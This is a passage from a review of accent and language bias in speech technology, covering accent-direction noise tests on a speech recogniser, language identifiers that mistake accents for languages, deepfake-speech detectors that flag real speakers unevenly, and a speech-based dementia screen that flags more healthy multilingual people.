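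Most of this increase had nothing to do with accent directions. Noise along randomly chosen directions widened the gap to 30.9 points, and noise with no preferred direction widened it to 29.7. Every kind of attack hurt recognition more for accents that the recogniser already handled badly. Compared with random directions, accent directions widened the gap by a further 0.9 points and raised the error rate by an average of 1.3 points across the seven accents. These differences disappeared when Parekh shuffled the accent labels, and with stronger noise the extra widening grew to 4.8 points. The effect is probably real but small. Parekh used only one set of random directions and one recogniser, so testing more of each would make the result more convincing.

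Parekh also tested whether weakening accent information would make the recogniser fairer. He halved the accent directions in layer 3 while the system transcribed the unaltered clips. The average error rate rose slightly, from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap rose from 21.3 to 21.7 points. He suggests that the directions that distinguish accents also help to distinguish speech sounds. Indian English may be an example, because the tongue position that marks a speaker as Indian also separates that speaker's "thin" from "tin", so a recogniser that ignored it would lose the difference between the two words.

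Adding a fixed direction moves all of a speaker's sounds by the same amount, so "thin" and "tin" stay as far apart as before, while reducing a direction brings them closer together. This may explain why Sun and colleagues succeeded where Parekh failed, although the two also used different systems. However, each accent has its own direction in Sun and colleagues' method, so it can help only once the speaker's accent is known.

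## Language identification that confuses accent with language

A spoken language identifier scores a recording for each language it covers and labels it with the highest-scoring one. Call centres use these labels to connect callers to operators who speak their language. Multilingual recognisers such as Whisper also identify the language before transcribing, so a mistake spoils the whole transcript. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026) reports that recognisers often transcribe Singaporean English as Bahasa (Malay or Indonesian) or Tamil.

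### Why accent works as a shortcut

A language identifier learns whichever features of speech predict the language label in its training data. In most training data, nearly everyone who speaks Dutch has a Dutch accent, so the sounds predict the label about as well as the words do. The sounds are also easier to learn, because a few vowels and consonants take less than a second, while recognising words would require some vocabulary in every language. Researchers call this kind of rule a shortcut, and it fails when a Dutch person speaks English with a Dutch accent.

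*VoxLingua107*, the most widely used training set, shows how accent and language come to coincide. Valk and Alumäe (2020) searched YouTube with phrases from 107 language editions of Wikipedia and kept videos whose titles and descriptions were in the right language. They didn't record speakers' accents. Volunteers found that about 15% of the segments had the wrong label or no speech, so Valk and Alumäe trained an identifier on the noisy data and deleted segments whose labels it rated as unlikely. This cut the wrong labels to 2%, but it also removed about 10% of the correctly labelled segments, and nobody checked whose speech those were. Such a filter would probably reject English with a strong Tamil accent, for example. If it did, the cleaning made accent an even better guide to the label.

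Titus, Silovsky and colleagues at Apple reported in *Improving Language Identification for Multilingual Speakers* (2020) that language identifiers with high average accuracy did very badly on some combinations of languages when speakers had accents. Kukk and Alumäe made a more controlled comparison in *Improving Language Identification of Accented Speech* (2022), using a corpus in which 20 L1 and 185 L2 speakers of Estonian did the same tasks in a studio. Their best audio-only model identified Estonian in 99.6% of the L1 clips and 51.8% of the L2 clips. Accuracy was higher for speakers who rated their own Estonian more highly, but even for proficient L2 speakers it remained below the L1 level.

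### Dutch-accented English labelled Dutch

In *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, Bafna and Wiesner (2025) examined which incorrect languages the models predicted. They mainly tested a model trained on VoxLingua107 that uses ECAPA-TDNN, a network design from speaker recognition. They cut all recordings into six-second pieces so that length could not affect the comparison.

| Test speech | Mainstream accents | L2 accents |
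|---|---|---|
| English, Common Voice | 87.6% | about 56% |
| English, EdAcc conversations | 73% | about 56% |
| German, Common Voice | 93.4% | 61.3% |
| French, Common Voice | 97.5% | 80.1% |

For English, "mainstream" means British, American and Canadian accents. The two English L2 figures are 55.8% and 57.0%, but the paper's text and its results table match them to different corpora. Results were worse in EdAcc than in Common Voice even for mainstream speakers, so some of the errors in EdAcc probably come from its conversational speech.

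Of the Dutch-accented English clips that the model mislabelled, it identified 82.6% as Dutch. Among its errors on Brazilian-accented English, it chose Portuguese half the time, and among its errors on Polish-accented German, it chose Polish a third of the time.

The wrong answers changed with the accent. Catalan speakers' English was often identified as Catalan, and Filipino speakers' English as Tagalog or Cebuano. General difficulty with unfamiliar speech would not produce that pattern. The Dutch figure alone would be weak evidence, because Dutch is closely related to English and might be a common wrong answer for any English clip.

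### Playing the audio in the wrong order

Bafna and Wiesner suspected that the models rely on short cues, such as single sounds and pairs of sounds, and ignore longer ones, such as words. To test this, they cut recordings of at least ten seconds into chunks of equal length and reversed the order of the chunks, while still playing each chunk forwards. With four-second chunks, a twelve-second clip made of parts A, B and C becomes C, B, A, and nearly every word stays intact. With quarter-second chunks, the clip becomes 48 fragments of two or three sounds each, and most words are split. This should make a model that depends on words fail, but barely affect one that only detects which sounds occur.

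They tried this on ECAPA-TDNN and two larger models, MMS and GEO. MMS is Meta's language identifier. GEO starts from the same pretrained encoder, but its developers first trained it on 3,000 hours of speech to guess where in the world a recording came from. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, so −37% would mean a fall from 80% to about 50%.

| Speakers | Model | 0.25 s chunks | 0.5 s | 1 s | 4 s |
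|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | ECAPA-TDNN | −2.7% | −0.7% | −0.5% | −0.2% |
| US English | MMS | −1.7% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −0.2% |
| US English | GEO | −6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Other accents | ECAPA-TDNN | −4.4% | −1.9% | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| Other accents | MMS | −5.6% | −0.9% | +1.1% | 0.0% |
| Other accents | GEO | −37.0% | −15.8% | −6.0% | −2.4% |

ECAPA-TDNN and MMS lost very little accuracy even when almost no words were intact. They must recognise English from cues that fit within a quarter of a second, and at that scale a Hindi speaker's English and Hindi have much in common. GEO lost more than a third of its accuracy on the accented clips, so it seems to use stretches of half a second to two seconds, or one to four words. It was also the most accurate of the three on accented speech.

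That link between using word order and coping with accents rests on one model, GEO, which was also trained differently from the others. Learning to place recordings on a map may have exposed it to more accents. Reversing also creates an abrupt join four times a second, and any disturbance may reduce performance more on accented clips, as Parekh found when he added noise to a recogniser's input. Inserting the same number of breaks without changing the order would show how much of GEO's drop in performance comes from the joins.

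Bafna and Wiesner also cut recordings into windows, had the model label each window separately, and took a majority vote. On accented EdAcc speech, GEO was right 84% of the time with two-second windows and 76% with eight-second ones. On the Speech Accent Archive, it did best with one-second windows (97.2%, against 88.5% at eight seconds). They suggest that GEO had adapted too closely to long sequences in common L1 accents. Cutting the input into short pieces is therefore an easy way to improve GEO's accuracy, though they chose the best window length using the same recordings on which they report results.

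ECAPA-TDNN did the opposite, rising from 51.5% to 65.1% on EdAcc as the windows grew from two to eight seconds. Bafna and Wiesner take this as a sign that it does capture long-range patterns. But it lost little from reversal, so a simpler explanation is that longer windows contain more sounds to average over.

### Adding the sequence of sounds

If the models ignore order, one remedy is to supply it. Bafna and Wiesner's repair works in four steps:

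1. A ready-made phonetic recogniser writes the clip as a sequence of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, without needing to know the language.
2. A small network that takes order into account turns this sequence into a list of numbers.
3. ECAPA-TDNN, which they left unchanged, produces its own list from the audio.
4. A new output layer combines the two lists and chooses the language.

An accent changes individual sounds, but a whole English sentence spoken in a Hindi accent still resembles English words more than Hindi ones. The new parts were trained only on VoxLingua107, so the improvement required no extra accented speech.

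The table gives accuracy before and after the repair, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the change in the per-accent average (for FLEURS, the per-language average).

| Test set | ECAPA-TDNN | With phoneme sequences | Change in per-group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, mainstream speech | 89.3% (89.0–89.6) | 86.6% (86.1–87.0) | −3.1 points |
| EdAcc, L2 English | 47.9% (40.1–56.2) | 57.4% (48.9–65.6) | +8.2 points |
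| Common Voice, L2 English | 34.5% (23.7–48.4) | 68.9% (61.2–76.1) | +24.6 points |
| Common Voice, L2 German and French | 63.8% (54.2–73.1) | 73.0% (63.3–81.0) | +7.6 points |

On Common Voice English, the original model's accuracy is 57.0% by one average and 34.5% by the other, which gives more weight to accents with more speech. The model must therefore have done worse on the larger accent groups, which probably include Indian English, the largest L2 group in Common Voice.

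Phoneme sequences alone are not enough to identify languages well. A model that used only them scored just 52.9% on FLEURS. But it scored 47.3% on the L2 English in Common Voice, compared with 34.5% for ECAPA-TDNN, and it made much the same errors whatever the speaker's accent.

### Why FLEURS would have rejected the better model

*FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) is the usual test for language identifiers. It uses 2,009 sentences from English Wikipedia that had already been translated into 101 other languages. Three native speakers read each sentence in each language, and the English is American. Every clip's accent therefore matches its language, so a system that classified accents and ignored words could in principle score 100%.

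The full repair lowers accuracy on FLEURS from 89.3% to 86.6%, with confidence intervals that don't overlap, so a developer who relied on FLEURS would keep the old model. Bafna and Wiesner also tried a simpler repair that averages the scores of ECAPA-TDNN and the phoneme model. It scored 89.5% on FLEURS but gained less than the full repair on all three accented sets, for example 11.9 points instead of 34.4 on Common Voice English. A developer with many L2 callers who used FLEURS to choose between the two repairs would pick the worse one.

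The full repair loses 2.7 points on mainstream speech, so it improves overall results only if enough callers are L2 speakers. If L2 callers gain 9.5 points, as in EdAcc, they must make up more than 22% of calls (2.7 / (2.7 + 9.5)). If they gain 34.4 points, as in Common Voice English, about 7% is enough. These thresholds are rough because the 2.7-point loss is an average over many languages in FLEURS, and the loss for English may be larger or smaller. In India, where nearly all English speakers are L2 speakers, the share would be far above either threshold.

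Kukk and Alumäe combined an audio model with one that classifies speech recognisers' transcripts. This raised language identification accuracy on L2 Estonian from 51.8% to 69.5% and left L1 Estonian at 99.5%. They gave the two models equal weight because choosing the weights by accuracy on native speech left only the audio model in use.

The intervals for the accented sets are wide (16 points for the original model on EdAcc) because they come from resampling whole speakers, and there are few speakers. Accuracy also varied widely between accents, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points across the 35 EdAcc groups. Their average therefore has a standard error of about 4.5 points (26.8/√35), or an interval of roughly ±9, and more speech from the same people would hardly narrow that interval. The FLEURS interval of ±0.3 points is about what 40,000 independent clips would give, and it applies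 only to the kind of speaker that FLEURS includes.

On EdAcc, the intervals before and after the repair overlap, but both models processed the same clips, so the improvement can be much more certain than either score. Bafna and Wiesner found that all the differences from ECAPA-TDNN were significant in a paired test. But that test counts clips instead of speakers, so it overstates the certainty. It would be better to resample speakers and calculate the improvement each time.

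### Replications and later identifiers

*Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports the same confusion in five versions of Meta's MMS language identifier. The largest, which covers 4,017 languages, labelled 93% of the L2 English clips in ALLSSTAR as English, 57% of those in L2-ARCTIC and only 14% of those in Svarah, the corpus of Indian English, although the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes Svarah fairly well. Most wrong labels were the speaker's first language or a related or neighbouring one, such as Punjabi or Telugu for Hindi speakers and Catalan for Spanish speakers.

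Kim and colleagues attribute the differences between the corpora to accent strength, taking a lower Whisper probability for the words in a clip as a sign of a stronger accent. Background noise and unusual vocabulary also lower this probability, so accent may explain only part of the differences.

Their repair needs no retraining and no accented speech. They took native English clips and native clips in the speakers' first languages, all from FLEURS, and found the direction û (a list of numbers of length 1) that best separates the two groups in the encoder's last layer. For each new clip, they removed the part of its representation x that lies along this direction:

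x′ = x − (û · x) û

The original output layer then classified x′. The share of clips labelled English rose by 51 to 71 percentage points on Svarah and 17 to 24 on L2-ARCTIC, depending on the version. It hardly changed for native speech in any language. Removing random directions did not help. Parekh had little success with a similar change to a speech recogniser, but a language identifier has less need to keep similar sounds apart. Kim and colleagues tested L2 speech only in English, so it is unclear whether the method would work for an American speaking Hindi.

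In *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Speech*, Patra, Sah and Jyothi (2026) counted how often MMS gave its two highest scores to Hindi and English on sentences that mix the two. It did so for 509 of 3,136 sentences. After they retrained a small part of the model on 80 clips of Hindi-accented English, the count rose to 915. Bengali-accented clips raised it to 864, but 80 clips of US English raised it only to 514. The model needed examples in the right accent, not just more English.

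Adding a class does not solve every accent problem. Fernandes and Choudhary's identifier has a class for Indian English with 13,039 hours of training speech, and its F1 score for that class is 0.89, the second lowest of 23. Only Hindi's is lower. All the English in its training and test data comes from Indian speakers, so accent and language coincide here too, and its scores cannot show whether it would label a Nigerian's English as English.

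A better way to expose shortcuts is to test systems on people who speak several languages. The TidyLang Challenge 2026 did this with Common Voice clips from 4,474 people, each recorded in two to ten languages. A system that relies on a speaker's voice, or on an accent that carries over between languages, would tend to give all of that speaker's clips the same label. *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* (Fang, He and Jiang, 2026) reports that the organisers' baseline averaged 40.3% across languages, while a version of ECAPA-TDNN trained further on the challenge data averaged 86.0%. It's uncertain how much of this gain comes from handling accent better, because the two systems differ in more than their use of shortcuts and there are no separate results for L1 and L2 speech.

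FLEURS is still the most prominent test of language identifiers. *Emilia2* (2026), which describes a large dataset for training speech generators, reports that its language identifier, FireRedLID, scores 97.2% on FLEURS, 92.1% on Common Voice and 88.5% on Chinese dialects. None of these is a test of L2 speech. The dataset's makers use FireRedLID to filter recordings, keeping only those whose language label has a confidence of at least 0.8. If FireRedLID confuses accent with language as other identifiers do, the filter would discard accented English or file it under another language. A similar error has already occurred on a large scale with Whisper, whose developers found that most of their supposed Welsh translation data was English that an identifier had mislabelled.

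## Synthetic speech detectors that flag real speakers

A synthetic speech detector scores how likely it is that a computer produced the voice in a recording. The voice may come from text-to-speech software, which reads text aloud, or from voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another. Banks can use detectors to protect accounts that customers open by voice, and social media platforms can use them to label fake recordings of politicians.

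A false positive, in which the detector calls a real person's voice fake, can lock a customer out of an account or lead the public to dismiss a genuine recording. Where fakes are rare, false positives can outnumber correct alarms. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are fake, and its detector catches 95 of the fakes and flags 1% of the real callers. It flags 999 real people, so only about 9% of the flagged callers are impostors. Human listeners may not correct such mistakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study with 1,768 participants, people judged real recordings less accurately than most kinds of fake.

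### What detectors learn from

Many detectors are trained on data from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions, begun in 2015, in which researchers try to tell real speech clips from synthetic ones. The 2019 edition is still commonly used for training. Its training set has 25,380 clips, of which only 2,580 are real. Its test set contains fakes from 13 generators, 11 of them absent from the training set, and the two sets share no speakers. However, all the real speech comes from one corpus, VCTK, whose speakers read sentences in a studio in Edinburgh. The 2019 test set therefore measures how detectors handle new fakes and new speakers, but not new recording conditions.

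A detector can do well on such a test by using cues that have little to do with speech synthesis. Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, cite earlier findings that detectors rely on the length of silences or on traces of audio compression. *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) suggests that detectors may also partly learn which voices are real, because speaker identity is correlated with the real or fake label in the training data.

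Kwok and colleagues tested how much the choice of real speech affects detectors' error rates by pairing the same fakes, from 164 generators, with nine kinds of real speech. The average equal error rates of three detectors were about 1% with VCTK, 3–5% with LibriSpeech's test-clean, 6–10% with its test-other, 7–14% with recordings of meetings and 12–22% with celebrity interviews. All three detectors had been trained on ASVspoof 2019, which includes speech from VCTK, and this probably explains much of the low error rate with VCTK.

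### Six detectors and five accents

*FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six detectors on real speech from Common Voice, whose speakers report their own accents. All six were trained on ASVspoof 2019. They covered the main designs, with two using hand-crafted acoustic measurements, two using spectrograms (images of the energy at each frequency over time) and two using the raw sound wave. On ASVspoof's own test set, their equal error rates ranged from 0.23% for Wav2Vec2-AASIST, the largest model, to 11.58% for MFCC-ResNet.

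About 0.9 million of the English clips had labels for accent, age and sex. For the accent comparison, Yadav and colleagues used only speakers in their twenties. They drew 4,900 clips by women and 8,100 by men for each of five accents, and repeated the draw five times. They paired every set with the same synthetic clips from ASVspoof's test set, so any difference between sets had to come from the real speech. To calculate false positive rates, they used the threshold at which each detector's false positive and false negative rates were equal on ASVspoof.

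The table gives the results, with men and women counting equally in the averages over all six detectors.

| Accent | Six detectors, false positives | Six detectors, equal error rate | Wav2Vec2-AASIST, false positives, women | Same, men | Wav2Vec2-AASIST, equal error rate, women | Same, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 77.5% | 41.2% | 21.5% | 27.4% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| US | 79.1% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 27.1% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
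| British | 81.1% | 41.5% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Australian | 84.8% | 44.0% | 61.5% | 21.8% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| South Asian | 87.5% | 42.9% | 73.8% | 55.1% | 18.6% | 7.3% |

On average, the detectors flagged South Asian and Australian speakers most often. The averages are so high because four of the six detectors flagged more than 80% of the real Common Voice clips in every group, and one of them flagged nearly every clip. Only Wav2Vec2-AASIST and a spectrogram detector called PS3DT flagged few enough clips for large differences between accents to show. PS3DT flagged 43% of the clips by Canadian women and 80% of those by Australian women.

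Most detectors also flagged men more often than women. Among Americans in their thirties, PS3DT flagged 81% of the men's clips and 42% of the women's.

### How much of the difference is accent?

Accent does not explain most of the false positives. Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged 0.23% of the real clips in ASVspoof but 27% of the clips by American men in Common Voice. Volunteers record Common Voice at home on their own equipment, and Mozilla distributes the clips as MP3 files, at about 52 kilobits per second judging by the size of the download. Compression at that rate may not explain much of the difference. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), ordinary compression at 48 kilobits per second raised a detector's equal error rate on ASVspoof 2019 only from 0.34% to 0.83%, although at 12 kilobits per second it reached 7.97%.

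Microphones and rooms may matter more. *AUDDT* (2025), which describes a toolkit for testing detectors on 31 datasets, notes that both can alter real speech or hide the traces of a fake. If volunteers with South Asian accents more often recorded on cheap phones, a detector that reacts to those phones would seem to react to their accent. Yadav and colleagues matched the groups by age and sex, but not by equipment, because Common Voice doesn't list it.

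The paper gives the number of clips in each group but not the number of people. In a recent version of Common Voice, Australians recorded 74 clips each on average, so the 4,900 clips from Australian women would come from about 66 typical contributors, or far fewer if some women recorded thousands. Repeating the draw five times does not address this, because it measured variation from the choice of clips, not from who had volunteered. The false positive rate for American men varied between draws with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, close to the 0.49 expected by chance for 8,100 independent clips (√(0.27 × 0.73 / 8,100)). For Australian men the standard deviation was 0.03 points, so the five draws must have contained almost the same clips.

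The Australian result looks most like an accident of this kind. Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged Australian women about twice as often as American women, but it flagged Australian men less often than any other group of men. A shared accent would probably not affect women and men in such opposite ways, but a few women who contributed many recordings on unusual microphones could easily produce this pattern. The same detector's result for South Asian speakers is more credible because it flagged them most often among both women and men, which are separate sets of speakers. That finding holds for only one detector, though, since PS3DT flagged British men more often than South Asian men.

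In tests by Yadav and colleagues, detectors did slightly better on Canadian speakers than on American ones. VCTK, the source of the real training speech in ASVspoof 2019, has more British and Irish speakers than American ones. Both facts weaken the researchers' suggestion that detectors work best on US accents because American voices dominate the training data.

Their experiment on stuttering does not separate bias from the effect of changing the corpus. The six detectors had an average equal error rate of 5.3% on ASVspoof, and 36.3% when the researchers replaced its real speech with podcast clips of people who stutter. They conclude that the detectors are biased against stuttering, but the same detectors averaged 41–44% on the accent groups in Common Voice, whose speakers were mostly fluent. Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged 70% of the stuttering clips, a larger share than in most Common Voice groups,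 but podcasts differ from Common Voice in many ways besides stuttering.

A corpus like ALLSSTAR would better separate the effects of accent from those of equipment, because its L1 and L2 speakers are students at one university reading the same sentences. The test would need only real speech, because it measures false positives.

### One threshold for everybody

The equal error rates in the table are much lower than the false positive rates. For South Asian women, Wav2Vec2-AASIST has an equal error rate of 18.6% and a false positive rate of 73.8%. The equal error rate is calculated with a threshold chosen for South Asian women alone, but a bank applies one threshold to all callers and usually doesn't know their accents.

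Equal error rate and the share of clips flagged at a fixed threshold can rank groups differently. Wav2Vec2-AASIST had a higher equal error rate on British women (5.5%) than on Australian women (4.7%), but at the threshold from ASVspoof it flagged 34% of the British clips and 62% of the Australian ones.

Yadav and colleagues also tried a more lenient threshold, at which each detector missed 8% of ASVspoof's fakes. Wav2Vec2-AASIST then flagged 0.9% of the clips by Canadian women and 27.5% of those by South Asian women. The gap shrank from 52 percentage points to 27, but the ratio between the two rates rose from about 3 to 30. A more lenient threshold can therefore reduce false alarms for most speakers while leaving one group with nearly all of those that remain.

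Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026), in *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection*, applied the same fixed threshold to men's and women's clips from ASVspoof 5, the latest edition. A detector called AASIST wrongly flagged 36% of the men's real clips and 28% of the women's as synthetic. Another, which used a spectrogram with frequencies spaced like musical notes, flagged 27% of the men's and 36% of the women's. Both detectors were trained on the same data, so the direction of the gap depended on the detector. Researchers have begun to vary the mix of men and women in the training data, as in *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026).

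*Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) argues that a detector's score is usable in court only after the detector has been validated and calibrated under the conditions of the case. If the disputed voice has an Indian accent and comes from a phone call, the examiner would need phone recordings of other people with Indian accents to see how often the detector flags them as synthetic.

### L2 speakers and Indian speakers

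Later studies have tested detectors on other accents, but they measured equal error rates. For *Detecting Spoof Voices in Asian Non-Native Speech*, Adila, Mawalim and Unoki (2024) recorded 10 Indonesians and 11 Thais reading English news sentences, and made fakes with three generators. They trained simple detectors on clips from ASVspoof 5. Except for one type that failed everywhere, the detectors had equal error rates of 7–13% on "native" speech and 36–43% on the Indonesian and Thai speech. When the researchers added some of the new speakers to the training data, the rates on Indonesian and Thai speech fell to 9–14%, while those on native speech rose slightly, to 8–15%.

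It is unclear how much of the original gap comes from accent. The Indonesians and Thais recorded in a soundproof room, while the speakers treated as native were LibriVox volunteers using their own equipment. LibriVox accepts readers with any accent, and nobody checked whether these volunteers were native speakers. The fakes also came from different generators. An equal error rate can't be used to tell whether a detector flagged real Thais or missed unfamiliar fakes. The real test speech came from only five Indonesians and Thais.

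*IndieFake Dataset* (Kumar, Verma and More, 2025) introduced real and fake clips of 50 Indian speakers of English, mostly from YouTube. Five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2021 had equal error rates of 24–51% on these clips and 23–70% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake internet clips without Indian speakers. The Indian clips were harder for three detectors and easier for two. Because the detectors also did poorly on other internet recordings, these results can't show much about Indian accents. The study gives no separate false positive rates.

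### The same voices in many datasets

Researchers have little data for comparing accents. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 datasets of real and fake speech. Only 19 give the number of male and female speakers, and almost none document accent, age, ethnicity or disability. This limits even studies that set out to measure fairness. *DeepFense* (2026), a software framework for building and comparing detectors, measures fairness by audio quality, gender and language, but not by accent.

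A few datasets outside the audit do cover accents, mainly in Spanish. *Comprehensive Layer-wise Analysis of SSL Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes HABLA, which has more than 22,000 real clips from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela. *HISPASpoof* (2025) covers six Spanish accents, with four speakers per accent.

The audit also found that many datasets take their real speech from the same few corpora, mainly VCTK, the Chinese corpus AISHELL, and corpora made from LibriVox recordings, including LJSpeech, which has a single female reader. The real speech in ASVspoof 5 also comes from LibriVox, through Multilingual LibriSpeech.

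Researchers often train a detector on one dataset and test it on another, and treat a good result as evidence that it will work on new speech. If both datasets come from VCTK, the test speech may come from the same people, recorded in the same studio, as the training speech. Four of the 39 datasets in the audit, including ASVspoof 2019, have 107 speakers, 46 men and 61 women. Two more have 109, 47 men and 62 women. VCTK has 109 speakers, so these six datasets almost certainly contain largely the same voices. A detector could score well on all six without ever processing speech from a Nigerian or Singaporean speaker.

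Staněk and colleagues warn that they could not measure the overlap exactly, because many dataset creators don't disclose which speakers they used or how they divided them. Two datasets may draw on the same corpus but have no speakers in common. The detector then couldn't recognize individual voices, but it could still have learned what the studio sounds like.

### Politicians in Europe

Some of the same researchers had already built a dataset with better labels, *SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025). They took 50 speakers from European Parliament recordings, five men and five women for each of five languages, and looked up their ages. They then made 236,000 fake clips with four generators. SCDF has no accent labels and does not mark whether people spoke their first language.

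The researchers tested five detectors, which had learned from ASVspoof 2019 or ASVspoof 5. For the one with the lowest overall error, the equal error rate ranged as follows:

| Grouping | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6.8% (women) | 7.4% (men) |
| Language | 5.3% (Czech) | 10.0% (German) |
| Age | 6.0% (20–39) | 10.0% (70 and over) |
| Generator | 1.4% (DDDM-VC) | 13.0% (F5-TTS) |

These figures are weak evidence about the risk to real speakers. For all five detectors, scores differed significantly between languages on the fake clips but not on the real ones. The detector's higher error for German may therefore come from missing more German fakes rather than flagging more real German speakers. Each language also has only 250 real clips, from ten people, compared with 47,200 fake ones, so a moderate difference between real speakers of different languages could easily go unnoticed.

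Another of the five detectors had an equal error rate of 15.4% for men and 11.7% for women, but 11.4% for both together. The combined rate can be lower than the rate for either sex only if, at the shared threshold, the detector mostly makes false alarms for one sex and mostly misses fakes of the other. Separate equal error rates can hide this difference, and the published figures do not show which sex gets the false alarms.

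### Politicians in Brazil

Gris and colleagues built a similar dataset from recordings of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. It has 2,000 real clips of 40 deputies, half of them women, from all five of the country's regions. The three detectors they tested have equal error rates of about 1% on ASVspoof 2019. Two of them flagged 90% and 95% of the real clips as synthetic. The best, DF-Arena-1B, which was trained on many datasets in several languages, flagged 42%.

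The researchers then compared how much different factors changed DF-Arena-1B's performance, in percentage points between the best and the worst condition:

| Factor | Gap | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Partial manipulation (how much of a clip is fake) | 83.7 | share of fakes detected |
| Generator | 51.8 | share of fakes detected |
| Compression format | 10.4 | share of fakes detected |
| Sex | 2.9 | equal error rate |
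| Region | 2.3 | equal error rate |

They conclude that the synthesis method and audio processing matter much more than who is speaking. The first three gaps are differences in the share of fakes detected and the last two are differences in equal error rate, so the two groups are not directly comparable. But equal error rates ranged from 6.3% to 44.8% across generators, so the generator is still by far the larger factor on that measure.

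The Brazilian study also has more consistent recording conditions than the one on Common Voice, because all the deputies spoke in the same institution, with similar microphones and acoustics. Region made little difference in the Brazilian study, whereas in Common Voice, Wav2Vec2-AASIST's equal error rate varied between accents by 4.8 points for men and 16.3 points for women. Some of that variation may come from equipment. However, the Brazilian study included only about eight deputies per region, and as experienced public speakers they may sound more alike than the people they represent. They also all spoke Brazilian Portuguese, presumably as a first language, so the study can't show how a detector would treat L2 speakers.

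The generator affects whether a detector catches a fake, but a real speaker's risk of being flagged depends more on how the recording is processed. After the researchers cleaned up the real clips with Resemble Enhance, a noise-removal program, DF-Arena-1B flagged 98.9% of them. It flagged 94.8% of real clips after compression to OGG and 18.7% after compression to MP3. The compressed sample included some cleaned-up clips, so these two rates are not strictly comparable with the 42% for the originals, but the choice of format clearly matters.

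Such effects can still fall on one accent more than another. WhatsApp sends voice messages as compressed OGG files. If people with a certain accent mostly reach a bank or a newsroom through voice messages, while others call or record in a studio, a detector that reacts only to compression will flag the first group more often. Gris and colleagues do not give false positive rates by region. The overall rate is 42%, and regional rates could differ in ways that a gap of 2.3 points in equal error rate would not show.

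## Screening and scoring people by their speech

Some speech classifiers are used to assess the speaker rather than the recording. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that companies already use speech software to score job interviews and that schools use it to score reading aloud. Researchers are also building classifiers to detect early signs of dementia from speech. A wrong result can keep someone from getting a job or send a healthy person for medical tests.

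### A dementia screen tested on healthy people

CognoMemory, an online screening tool developed in Sheffield, uses a virtual agent to ask people 14 questions. They say what has been in the news, recall when they left school, describe a picture and read a text aloud. Their answers can show signs of early dementia, such as less varied vocabulary, repetition, simpler language and longer pauses.

Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, checked how often classifiers that screen speech for cognitive problems flag healthy people. They recorded 1,395 people for a total of 263 hours. The core training data came from 974 people who spoke only English, of whom 56 had dementia, 150 had mild cognitive impairment (which leads to dementia in about half of cases) and 768 were healthy. The test groups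 were 219 healthy monolingual English speakers and 202 healthy multilingual people from community centres in Sheffield and Bradford.

The recogniser NeMo transcribed the answers. Some classifiers used only acoustic measurements of the voice, some used counts of the words in the transcript, and others were small language models given the transcript. The table gives the results for the language models, which were the most accurate. The number of words per person is the total length of a group's NeMo transcripts divided by the number of people in the group.

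| Healthy test group | People | Words per person | Called MCI | Called dementia | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, aged 40–55 | 163 | 1,161 | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| English only, aged 80 and over | 56 | 1,266 | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| Somali | 54 | 908 | 25% | 12% | 37% |
| Chinese | 47 | 799 | 18% | 10% | 28% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 921 | 24% | 7% | 31% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 650 | 10% | 25% | 35% |

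Overall, the classifiers flagged 13.2% of the monolingual people and 33.2% of the multilingual people, a difference of 20 points with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 28. Age does not explain the difference, since the multilingual groups had average ages of 41 to 56, and even monolingual people over 80 had a false positive rate of only 16%.

The true gap may be larger for people whose community is missing from the training data. When Pahar and colleagues tested the Somali group, they split it into five parts, added four of them to the training data and tested on the fifth. The classifier had therefore learned from about 43 healthy Somali speakers, which probably made it more likely to classify the others as healthy. The researchers also trained classifiers on DementiaBank, a public collection of recordings, and tested them on CognoMemory's picture description. These classifiers flagged 42%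 of multilingual and 30% of monolingual people, and this time the acoustic classifier also did significantly worse on the multilingual groups. These results come from a single task, however, and the training recordings differ from CognoMemory's in other ways.

### Why a fair transcript was not enough

NeMo got 39% of words wrong for healthy monolingual people in the training data and 37–43% for the four multilingual groups, so the classifiers worked from transcripts of similar quality. Pahar and colleagues also found no significant difference for the other two recognisers, but that result is less convincing because Whisper got 60% of words wrong for Somali speakers and wav2vec 2.0 did worse on every multilingual group than on any monolingual one. Only 14 of the 101 South Asian participants had the manual transcripts needed to calculate an error rate.

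Similar word error rates can hide differences that matter to a classifier, because the rate counts every word equally. In a fluency task, people typically name as many animals as they can in a minute. Dropping "giraffe" from the transcript makes the person seem less fluent, while dropping an "um" does no harm. All three recognisers made the most errors on CognoMemory's two fluency tasks, and the gap between monolingual and multilingual people was among the clearest there. Both kinds of text classifier also did significantly worse on multilingual people in the reading task. Everyone read the same text, so the transcripts could differ only through transcription errors or misreading, which suggests that these cause some of the problem.

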